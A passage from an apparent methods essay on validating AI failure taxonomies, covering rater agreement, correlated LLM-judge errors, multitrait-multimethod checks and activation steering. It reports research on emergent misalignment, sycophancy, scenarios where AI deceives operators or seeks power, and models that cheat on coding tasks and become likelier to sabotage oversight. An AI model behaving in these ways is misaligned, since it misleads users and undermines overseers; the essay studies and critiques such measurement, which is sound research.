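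The study is small, as Beesetty acknowledges. It covers only school mathematics, one category and one inspector. The claim that other published failure rates have similar faults is a hypothesis. Only one person per language took part in each round, so differences between languages could come from how strict the reviewer was or from how models fail in that language. Beesetty reviewed the Telugu answers in the first round. Both groups of people saw the same worked example and may have agreed because it led them to the same narrow reading. The results don't show that model rankings would change, because two raters can disagree about individual failures and still produce similar totals for each model.

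### Weak categories behind a single figure

One kappa for a whole taxonomy can hide a category that raters apply badly. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. They agreed well on the type of step at which the failure occurred (0.811 on a version of kappa for several raters), but much less on whether a run showed repeated or stalled progress (0.374). When the researchers settled the final labels, they added 123 category decisions, 86 of them for repeated or stalled progress. The raters had evidently often missed this category, so one rater's labels would probably have understated its frequency.

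LLM judges can have the same weakness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.51 between human labels and an LLM judge adjusted over 14 rounds, compared with 0.66 between people. The judge averaged 0.61 on its six best categories, but it applied another category, "Unverified Claim", about a tenth as often as it should have. Its labels might be good enough to test a fix for one of those six, but a developer who chose what to fix based on how often the judge applied each category would overlook unverified claims.

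Concrete definitions seem to help raters agree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two people sorted 30 mistakes made by LLM judges into seven categories and disagreed about only one mistake (kappa = 0.957). The researchers credit definitions based on observable behaviour. The sample was small, though, and the raters had the correct outcome and the judges' stated reasoning, which would have made the task easier.

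Agreement figures also depend on who the raters were and when their agreement was measured. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 for the names of failures, but one of the two reviewers was a language model, and the researchers warn against reading the figures as agreement between people. Initial agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts reached 0.85 in the fifth round of revising their categories. As with MAST, agreement on new traces would be a better guide.

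### Agreement among models

Many teams use several LLM judges and treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, using failures by school pupils rather than AI systems. They sorted transcripts of mathematics tutoring into five categories: uncertainty, use of numbers from a different problem, choice of the wrong operation, a conceptual gap, and a procedural slip. A sixth label, "not applicable", covered transcripts with too little information. Two researchers independently labelled 100 wrong or incomplete responses, with a kappa of 0.588, then discussed the 29 they disagreed on until they had a reference label for each.

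Three models from different companies labelled the same responses. They agreed with the reference at 0.524 to 0.597 and with each other at 0.755 to 0.781. Their majority vote agreed with the reference at 0.568, no better than the best single model. All three tended to diagnose conceptual gaps, and they used "not applicable" for only 9 or 10 of the 100 responses, compared with 21 in the reference. In one transcript, a pupil completed two divisions correctly before the recording became unclear. The people declined to diagnose this pupil, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

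Each model was about as close to the reference as the two people had been to each other, so the comparison does not show that the models were worse than a person. Shared training may explain the high agreement among models, but other parts of the setup may also have contributed. All three received the same codebook and the same 17 worked examples, and each gave the majority answer from three attempts, which removes some random variation. Whatever its source, the models' shared lean towards conceptual gaps makes their agreement weak evidence of accuracy.

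Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information is lost when judges share errors. Their judges chose the better of two responses instead of naming a type of failure, so the figures may not carry over to taxonomies. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges in the study had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4.

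Judges can make the same errors because they share beliefs about the subject. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. Two judges applying a failure taxonomy with the same false belief might both overlook a factual error and attribute the failure to a later step.

### Disagreement about where a run failed

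Labeling a failure by its cause requires finding where the run went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced MP-Bench, a benchmark for which three experienced AI engineers, hired after interviews and trial annotations, read 289 traces. Each engineer independently marked every step they judged to have contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one engineer marked a step, each of the others also marked it about 48% of the time, on average.

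In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several reasonable explanations. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and treats an early attempt to write code as a mistake, while another finds it acceptable. This is plausible, but people could also disagree because they overlook steps in a long trace or set different thresholds for calling something a mistake. The researchers deliberately didn't tell the engineers which strategies to treat as correct, so their percentages reflect all of these differences.

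Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, told annotators that the decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable or, if a later agent had the job of catching the error, the step where that agent failed to catch it. Initial agreement among three annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.72 on the agent responsible and 0.64 on the step. These figures are not directly comparable with those for MP-Bench, because each annotator chose one step per trace, while MP-Bench annotators could mark as many as they liked. The rule probably raised agreement, but it settles by convention a question that an engineer might want to leave open. If an agent invents a fact and a checker misses it, annotators who follow the rule will agree that the checker is responsible, even if the first agent would be easier to fix.

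Raters also need enough information. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures from an earlier benchmark, Who&When, whose traces contain the agents' outputs but not the inputs they received. They judged that in at least 21% of cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from these traces. Clearer definitions would not help much in such cases, and raters who agreed might be making the same guess.

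### The cost of unreliable labels

Under simple assumptions, kappa determines how much of a real difference between categories will survive in the data. Suppose two categories are equally common and two raters each label a failure correctly with probability a, whichever category it belongs to. Their errors are independent, so they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². Each rater uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is ½. Then

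κ = [a² + (1 − a)² − ½] / ½ = (2a − 1)²

and therefore 2a − 1 = √κ. A kappa of 0.64, for example, corresponds to raters who are right 90% of the time.

Now suppose an experimenter compares two repairs. Let d₁ be the advantage of the first repair over the second among failures that truly belong to category 1, and d₂ its advantage in category 2. The category-by-intervention interaction is d₁ − d₂. Of the failures that one rater labels as category 1, a share a really belong there and the rest belong to category 2. If mislabelled failures respond to repairs in the same way as others of their true category, the measured advantage for label 1 is ad₁ + (1 − a)d₂, and for label 2 it is ad₂ + (1 − a)d₁. Subtracting gives

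(2a − 1)(d₁ − d₂) = √κ × (d₁ − d₂)

The measured interaction is the true one multiplied by the square root of kappa.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the richer harness beat the stronger model by 10 percentage points on malformed calls and fell 55 points behind it on missing facts, an interaction of 65 points. Less reliable labels would change the results as follows:

| Kappa | Labels correct | Harness advantage, "malformed call" | Harness advantage, "missing fact" | Measured interaction |
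|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +10 | −55 | 65 |
| 0.66 | 91% | +4 | −49 | 53 |
| 0.25 | 75% | −6 | −39 | 33 |
| 0.09 | 65% | −13 | −32 | 20 |

With a kappa of 0.66, as between the two groups of people in Beesetty's study, most of the interaction remains. Below about 0.48, the harness no longer appears to be the better repair for malformed calls, as it would with correct labels. A developer would wrongly conclude that the stronger model was best for everything and that the distinction did not matter. A larger sample, with roughly 1/κ times as many failures, would make the smaller interaction easier to detect but would not restore the harness's advantage.

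Statisticians have studied this problem in medicine for decades. Kraemer, in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (1979), analysed how reliability affects the bias and precision of estimates and the power of tests. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, from epidemiology, relates kappa to how misclassification weakens associations, but cautions that kappa depends strongly on how common a condition is.

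The square-root rule therefore needs care with rare categories. Suppose a category covers 5% of failures and raters are right 90% of the time about both members and non-members. Kappa falls from 0.64 to about 0.25, although the raters are no less accurate. Only 32% of the failures they place in the category belong there, because non-members are so common that those included by mistake outnumber the true members. The measured interaction shrinks to about 0.32 of its true size, while the square root of kappa would predict 0.50.

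When models share errors, the rule overestimates how much of an interaction survives. In the study by Cohn and colleagues, agreement among the models was about 0.77, which would imply that 88% survives. But if the human reference is correct, the surviving share is closer to each model's kappa with that reference, about 0.56, because a rater's kappa with the truth equals 2a − 1 in this simple case. If the models' errors had been independent, agreement among them would have been about 0.56², or 0.31. These figures are rough because the study had six labels of unequal frequency and the human reference may itself contain mistakes. Still, an investigator who estimates the loss from agreement between two LLM judges is likely to underestimate it, and should also compare the judge's labels with those of people who worked independently.

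## Comparison with other tests and with activity inside the model

Raters who agree may all have been misled by the same trace, so a developer also needs a separate test of the failure. If an LLM judge marks invented facts more often in one version of an agent than in another, the developer can look up the references in both versions' answers and count those that do not exist. The judge's ratings and the count should agree. The count should predict other failures, such as ignoring instructions, much less well, because a count that predicted every failure equally well would not be measuring invented facts in particular.

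Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske called these two kinds of support convergent and discriminant evidence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), they proposed that psychologists measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. A high correlation between two measures may come from a shared trait or a shared method, and researchers cannot tell which from a single pair of measures.

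### Two failures measured by two methods

Suppose a developer measures how often many versions of an agent invent facts and ignore instructions. An LLM judge rates both failures from the transcripts, and a program counts missing references and broken formatting rules. The two failures are unrelated, but the judge gives versions that write untidily worse ratings on both. The hypothetical correlations below show the result.

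| | Judge: invented facts | Judge: ignored instructions | Program: invented facts | Program: ignored instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: invented facts | 1 | | | |
| Judge: ignored instructions | 0.49 | 1 | | |
| Program: invented facts | 0.48 | 0 | 1 | |
| Program: ignored instructions | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 |

These figures follow from a simple model in which every quantity has a variance of 1 and untidiness is unrelated to either failure:

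judge's rating = 0.6 × true failure rate + 0.7 × untidiness + noise

program's count = 0.8 × true failure rate + noise

The correlation between two measures is the product of their weights on the factor they share. The judge and the program share the true rate of invented facts, so their correlation is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The judge's two ratings share only untidiness, so their correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

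Campbell and Fiske's first criterion is that two measures of the same failure should correlate clearly above zero, and here they do. That correlation should also be higher than the correlations between different failures, even when the same method measures both, but here it is 0.48, below the 0.49 between different failures. Finally, the failures should be related in the same way whichever method the developer uses, but they look related only in the judge's ratings, not in the program's counts. A developer who had only the judge's ratings might merge the two categories or look for a common cause.

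Using a second LLM judge instead of the program would make the results look better without improving them. If the second judge is as accurate as the first, and their reactions to untidiness correlate at 0.8, their ratings of invented facts will correlate at 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.49, or about 0.75. The only warning would be a correlation of 0.39 between one judge's rating of invented facts and the other's rating of ignored instructions, which a developer who measured a single category would not see.

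Researchers have compared several methods on emergent misalignment, a failure in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after they further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training them on insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions. They then trained the models on correct answers to reverse the misalignment. An LLM judge scored how harmful the models' answers were, fixed rules scored their multiple-choice answers about what they would prefer to do, and the models rated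 themselves on scales such as good versus evil. Across 15 original, misaligned and realigned models, harmfulness scores correlated with multiple-choice scores at 0.90 and with self-ratings at 0.79.

Bias in the judge cannot explain this agreement, because the judge scored only one of the three measures. But training had pushed the 15 models into widely separated groups, and any two measures that training affects would correlate across such groups. The study also provides little discriminant evidence, because the models' self-ratings on six contrasts, including honest versus dishonest and helpful versus unhelpful, all moved together. The measures also diverged after realignment, when a developer would most need them to agree. The models trained on trivia still averaged 0.43 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.09 for harmful intentions and 0.14 for self-ratings. Part of this gap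 may come from the scoring, since Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt.

### Groups that should differ

An investigator can also apply a measure to groups already known to differ and see whether it separates them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) checked a benchmark of 4,174 short scenarios this way in *Alignment Pretraining*. Each scenario offers an AI system one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving its operators or acquiring power. The researchers fine-tuned four of their own models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, and confirmed that emergent misalignment appeared in every case. All the fine-tuned models chose the misaligned action substantially more often than before fine-tuning.

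This result shows that the benchmark responds to misalignment produced in another way and measured with other questions. It provides little evidence about the categories within the benchmark, because the overall score can rise whether or not "deception" and "power seeking" are different failures. To show that they are different, the researchers would need some models trained only to deceive and others only to seek power, and each group would have to score worse mainly on its own category.

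Tice and colleagues also gave the benchmark to GPT-5.2 under two sets of instructions. The model chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to pick what a misaligned AI would choose. The intended answers are therefore clear to a capable model. A weaker model might choose the misaligned action because it misunderstood the scenario, and its score would then partly measure capability.

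In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues raised this problem for safety benchmarks in general. They combined each model's results on standard tests into one capability score, then correlated that score with safety benchmark scores across models. Many of the safety scores, including those on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose with capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, these benchmarks lacked discriminant evidence. The check is still worth making, although the correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier and may not hold for current ones.

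The models in *Alignment Pretraining* pass a version of it. They all have 6.9 billion parameters and differ mainly in how much their training text says about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. On one part of the benchmark, they chose the misaligned action between 9% and 51% of the time. The training that produced the 9% rate lowered average performance on seven capability tests by at most 4 percentage points, so capability cannot explain a range that wide. The extra training text for the model with the lowest rate described scenarios from that part of the benchmark. However, on 1,503 questions that the researchers had kept out of the training text, its rate was 6%, compared with 40% for the ordinary model, so it had not simply learned the answers.

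A check on known groups also assumes that the groups differ in the way their names suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Its apparent recovery and resistance had depended largely on answer length.

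Rao and colleagues' results show that a group of "realigned" models may differ from the others in something as superficial as answer length. They do not show that the original misalignment is an artefact, because the study reproduced it. The same training made the model answer harmless questions badly, but the study found no strong effect on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests. This discriminant evidence suggests that emergent misalignment and willingness to help with harmful requests are different failures.

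Length or format could also have affected the known-group check in *Alignment Pretraining*, which compared fine-tuned models with models that had no such fine-tuning. A better comparison group would be fine-tuned on sound advice of the same length on the same questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) made nearly this comparison with GPT-4o. Copies trained on incorrect answers became misaligned and copies trained on correct answers did not, so fine-tuning on advice is not enough to cause the failure.

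### Directions in a model's activations

Tests of behaviour cannot always show whether two failures arise in the same way, so some researchers look inside the model. A language model divides text into small pieces called tokens and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called its activations, which the next layer uses. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for a direction in which the points move when a behaviour is present.

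The simplest estimate is a difference in means. The researcher records activations for examples with and without the behaviour, averages each set and subtracts:

w = (average with the behaviour) − (average without it)

With only two numbers per token, averages of (3, 2) and (1, 2) would give the direction w = (2, 0), which is the first average minus the second. The researcher can score a new example by how far it lies along w. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

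A good score shows that the activations contain information about the behaviour, but the model may not use that information. Steering tests whether it matters. The researcher adds a multiple of w to the activations h while the model is running,

h′ = h + αw

and records how often the behaviour occurs. A positive α should make it more common and a negative α less common. Researchers can also remove the direction, by setting each point's position along it to zero, and see whether the behaviour stops.

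A researcher can test whether two categories are separate by steering the model along the direction for one and measuring the behaviours in both. If the same mechanism produces both behaviours, both should change. If only the targeted behaviour changes, the model can produce one without the other, provided the second behaviour had room to change.

Researchers also compare the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A value near zero is weaker evidence of a difference between two categories than it seems, because two random directions in a model with 5,120 numbers per token, such as Qwen2.5-14B, usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. A high similarity is more surprising.

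### Dividing sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing too much with a user or flattering them, and many benchmarks report it as a single score. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) divides it into sycophantic agreement, in which a model endorses a false claim although it knows the right answer, and sycophantic praise, such as telling the user they are brilliant. The paper compares both with genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true. Its examples come from arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts, and they vary the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently.

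In Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07, and in the middle layers the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise stayed below 0.2 with both throughout. Steering produced the following average changes across layers, in percentage points:

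| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These results support separating praise from agreement. Sycophantic agreement was close to 0% before steering, so it had plenty of room to rise when the researchers increased praise, but in Qwen3-30B it barely did. The separation was weaker in Llama, where increasing praise changed another behaviour by 7.9 points.

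The evidence for separating the two kinds of agreement is weaker. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer, so before steering it agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. If the model had a single tendency to agree, increasing it would mainly raise agreement with false claims, and reducing it would mainly lower agreement with true ones, because the other rate had little room to change. The researchers increased sycophantic agreement (with false claims) and reduced genuine agreement (with true ones), so a single tendency could have produced the same selective results.

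The divergence of the two directions has a similar alternative explanation. Suppose the model has one signal of strength A for agreement and another, at right angles to it, of strength T for whether the user's claim is true. If true and false claims, and agreement and disagreement, occur in equal combinations, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to A + T and the direction for sycophantic agreement to A − T. Their cosine similarity is

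(A² − T²) / (A² + T²)

This value is 1 in layers where the model does not yet represent whether the claim is true (T = 0), and it falls to 0 when the two signals are equally strong. The drop from 0.99 to 0.07 could therefore mean that the model starts to represent truth in its middle layers, with no separate mechanism for sycophancy. The researchers leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

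Their tests on harder material help with the first problem. On 2,451 questions adapted from TruthfulQA, Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers before steering, so the rate had room to rise or fall. Steering along sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other, and steering along genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other. The results were mixed in longer conversations with a persistent user. The sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction, but the two had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals respectively.

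Whether a category should be divided may also depend on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two kinds of sycophancy, giving in to a false factual claim and adopting a user's opinion. They trained a simple classifier on activations from one kind and tested it on the other, then did the same with steering directions.

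| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual classifier tested on factual cases (AUROC) | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual classifier tested on opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion classifier tested on opinion cases | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion classifier tested on factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, steering with either direction changed opinion and factual sycophancy by similar amounts. In Llama, each direction worked much better on its own kind of sycophancy. Steering Llama with two separately adjusted directions reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% and factual sycophancy to 9%, compared with 14% and 11% for one combined direction. Some of this improvement may come from having two settings to adjust instead of one, because Baez and colleagues report the lowest rate among the combinations they tried. The internal evidence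 supports a taxonomy that separates the two kinds in Llama, but gives little support for the separation in Gemma.

### Merging forms of emergent misalignment

Internal evidence can also suggest that categories with different names belong together. A person sorting failures by subject would probably put harmful car-repair advice and insecure code in different categories. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write questions with correct and incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on the incorrect answers from any field made GPT-4o misbehave on 44 unrelated prompts.

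To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most in the misaligned models, steered GPT-4o with each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment.

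Choosing the best ten of 1,000 features probably exaggerates their measured effects somewhat, but it does not as easily explain why the same feature works in models trained on different subjects. The merged category still has limits, because models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight but did not become broadly misaligned.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a common mechanism before any harmful training. Nadaf showed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences for four subjects, including code, had an overlap score of 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random differences. When Nadaf removed the directions these differences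 shared throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing, and adding the shared directions to the model without harmful training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence for one mechanism in that model, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have blocked the learning altogether instead of only its spread to other subjects.

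The main challenge to a single category comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different data had similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues found the same for data in the form of advice or ordinary conversation, but not for code:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
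|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If both models had failed through the same direction, removing either one should have lowered the rate. Comparing these results with the effect of removing a random direction would show how much of the increase came from simply disturbing the model. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating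 Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses random and wrong-source directions as controls across four families of models.

These findings are compatible with a shared feature like the one in GPT-4o. A difference in means combines everything that changed during training, so two directions can share a component and still have a low cosine similarity. Suppose training on advice adds a shared component of size 1 and an advice-related one of size 1, while training on code adds the same shared component and a code-related one of size 3. If the three components are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity of the two directions is 1 / (√2 × √10), or about 0.22. This would explain the low similarities in Olmo, but not why removing the code direction made the other model worse.

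Li and colleagues also found that misalignment depended on how close a question was to the training data. They measured this distance in the original model's activations, before the harmful training, and compared it with how "evil" an LLM judge rated the trained model's answers. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, so more distant questions tended to draw less harmful answers. They correlated averages for groups of up to 20 questions, and individual answers would be harder to predict. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise reports that misalignment is uneven across questions and partly predictable from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Two models labelled "emergently misaligned" may therefore fail on different questions, which matters to a developer deciding where to look for failures.

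The evidence supports one category for models misaligned by training on various kinds of bad advice. It is less clear that models trained on insecure code belong in the same category, and the answer may differ between GPT-4o and the smaller open models.

### Objections to internal evidence

Errors in labels affect any direction estimated from them. Random errors shrink the difference in means but keep its orientation, so stronger steering can compensate. Systematic errors change the orientation. Suppose that two groups of equal size are labelled as failures and non-failures, and that 80% of the labels in each are correct. The labeller is also more likely to label long answers as failures, so 90% of the examples labelled as failures are long, compared with 50% of the others. The estimated direction then contains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the failure's direction and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 of the direction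 for length. If these two directions have equal magnitude and are at right angles, the estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with the correct direction, and steering along it will also change the length of answers.

Researchers can avoid some of these errors by using labels that do not require a judge. Vennemeyer and colleagues defined agreement by comparing the model's answer with the user's claim and the known correct answer. Baez and colleagues used labels from GPT-5, which matched a person's in 88 of 100 cases. They also trimmed their data until sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations had the same average length. They acknowledge that trimming controls for length but not for differences they did not think of.

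Separate directions may also reflect separate wording. A direction for praise, for example, might represent only complimentary language. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied the phrases and included similar but neutral ones, such as "perfectly adequate", which makes a simple match on words less likely. Nadaf controls wording more strictly by keeping the response identical and changing only the description of the speaker. Even so, directions for formal versus casual style overlapped more across subjects (0.801) than the reckless-versus-cautious directions did. Nadaf responds that the shared reckless-versus-cautious directions lie mostly outside the shared style directions, with an overlap of 0.182. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, the change of format alone reduced the similarity to 0.46, which shows why such controls are necessary.

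Steering can succeed even when a category has more than one mechanism. If a researcher puts two kinds of sycophancy under one label, the estimated direction will be roughly an average of both, and steering along it can change both even if their mechanisms are separate. A fairer test is to estimate the direction from one kind and apply it to the other, as Baez and colleagues did.

Several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found features whose activity fell during harmful training, and restoring that activity made misaligned models behave better. For many of these features, suppressing them in the original model caused little misalignment. The failure thus seems to involve less activity in helpful features as well as more in toxic ones.

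In another example, Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with the same models instructed to act evil. Both gave harmful answers, but the harm from training declined with distance from the training data (an average correlation of −0.75 across four models), while the harm from instructions showed almost no such pattern on average (−0.08). The correlations varied widely between models, however. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.65 after training and −0.66 with the evil instructions, so this test provides no evidence that the two mechanisms differ in that model.

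A category that includes several mechanisms is a problem when a developer expects one repair to fix every failure in it. Removing a direction in the model's activations is more informative than adding one, because removal can show whether other mechanisms still cause the failure, and addition shows only that one mechanism can. If removal stops the failure in some cases and leaves it unchanged in others, the developer has a reason to divide the category.

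Evidence from activity inside the model covers only part of a taxonomy of agent failures. It requires access to the model's activations, which most developers who use commercial models do not have. It also cannot locate a fault outside the model. If a harness deletes the conversation history, for example, the model may correctly process what remains, and a developer has to change the harness to find the cause.

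## Improvement after changes guided by a taxonomy

Researchers most often defend a failure taxonomy by sorting a system's failures, making a change that the categories suggest, and showing that the system then succeeds more often. This is fair evidence that the taxonomy is useful, but it doesn't test the categories themselves. A change that helped equally with every kind of failure would produce the same gain, and a developer might have thought of the change without sorting the failures.

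A disappointing result is just as hard to interpret, since the diagnosis may be correct even if no one knows how to fix the problem. In case studies for an early version of the MAST paper, the researchers rewrote the agents' role descriptions and changed the order in which agents pass work to one another. In ChatDev, for example, they replaced a one-way sequence with a loop. They reported an improvement of 15.6% for ChatDev but concluded that simple fixes were not enough, and took this as a sign that MAST reflects basic design problems rather than quirks of particular systems. A larger gain would presumably have counted in the taxonomy's favour too, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against it.

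### Six patterns and one prompt in PARLEY

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents attempt four kinds of puzzle in which each agent lacks something the other has. In one, an agent sees a map but cannot move, and has to direct a partner who can move but cannot see it. The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles.

GPT-4o then read each conversation and described each error in 5 to 12 words, without mentioning the puzzle. This gave 1,621 descriptions. A second model converted them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a clustering algorithm arranged them in a tree. The researchers cut the tree into three groups and split each group in two. The taxonomy has six patterns because this procedure always produces six, however the errors are distributed.

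To find out which patterns matter, Hernandez and Wilson compared the successful and failed conversations among the same 400. Failure to act on feedback occurred in 78.5% of the failed conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones. Part of this difference comes from conversation length. Conversations ended when the pair solved the puzzle or reached 30 turns, so every failed pair used all 30, while successful pairs took 11 on average. The failed pairs had more turns in which to make errors of any kind. They also received more feedback that they could ignore, because a pair that solves the puzzle at once is never told that it is wrong. The statistical model adjusted for puzzle type and the other patterns, but not for length.

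The most common pattern, poor verification, was more frequent in successful conversations (89.3%) than in failed ones (70.3%). Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs check their work more and so have more chances to check it badly. If so, a developer who prioritized fixes by frequency would start with errors from which pairs usually recover.

For the intervention, they added the same instructions to both agents' prompts and ran 200 new conversations. The success rate rose by 10 percentage points to 70.5% (p = 0.019; the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 2 to 18 points). It rose on all four puzzles, though not significantly on any single one. The puzzles were newly generated, so the gain is not an artifact of the conversations that produced the taxonomy. The paper says that the experiment helps to "validate the taxonomy" and that the instructions contain one directive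 for each pattern. It does not say which directive addresses which pattern, but the wording suggests the following matches.

| Pattern | Share of error descriptions | Closest directive |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the screen | 5.6% | None (the nearest is "challenge your assumptions") |
| Poor spatial reasoning | 6.0% | None |
| Losing track of progress | 15.1% | "Systematic elimination" |
| Not acting on feedback | 21.2% | "Process all feedback" and "adapt your strategy" |
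| Poor verification | 34.7% | "Calibrate your confidence" |
| Unclear communication | 17.4% | "Precise communication" |

None of the directives is about screenshots, positions, routes or obstacles. Under "Challenge your assumptions", an agent is meant to treat its first interpretation as a hypothesis, which might lead it to look at the screen again, but the same advice would suit any of the six patterns. Three directives cover what to do after a failed attempt. The instructions look more like general advice on solving puzzles with a partner than a separate treatment for each pattern.

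If each directive worked by reducing its own pattern, the puzzles with the most untreated errors should have improved least. The map puzzle produced 81.6% of the spatial errors but improved most, by 13 points. The grid puzzle produced 96.7% of the visual errors and improved least, by 7 points. The 6-point difference has a standard error of about 11, so this is not strong evidence either way. Counting the six patterns again under the new prompt would have been more informative, but Hernandez and Wilson report only success rates and conversation lengths.

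The experiment also did not test the six directives separately, so it is unclear whether all of them contributed or whether one, such as never resubmitting a rejected answer, produced the whole gain. It also lacked a comparison with a generic prompt of the same length telling the agents to work carefully and check their answers, which is needed to tell whether the gain depended on the taxonomy.

### Several vocabularies in one procedure

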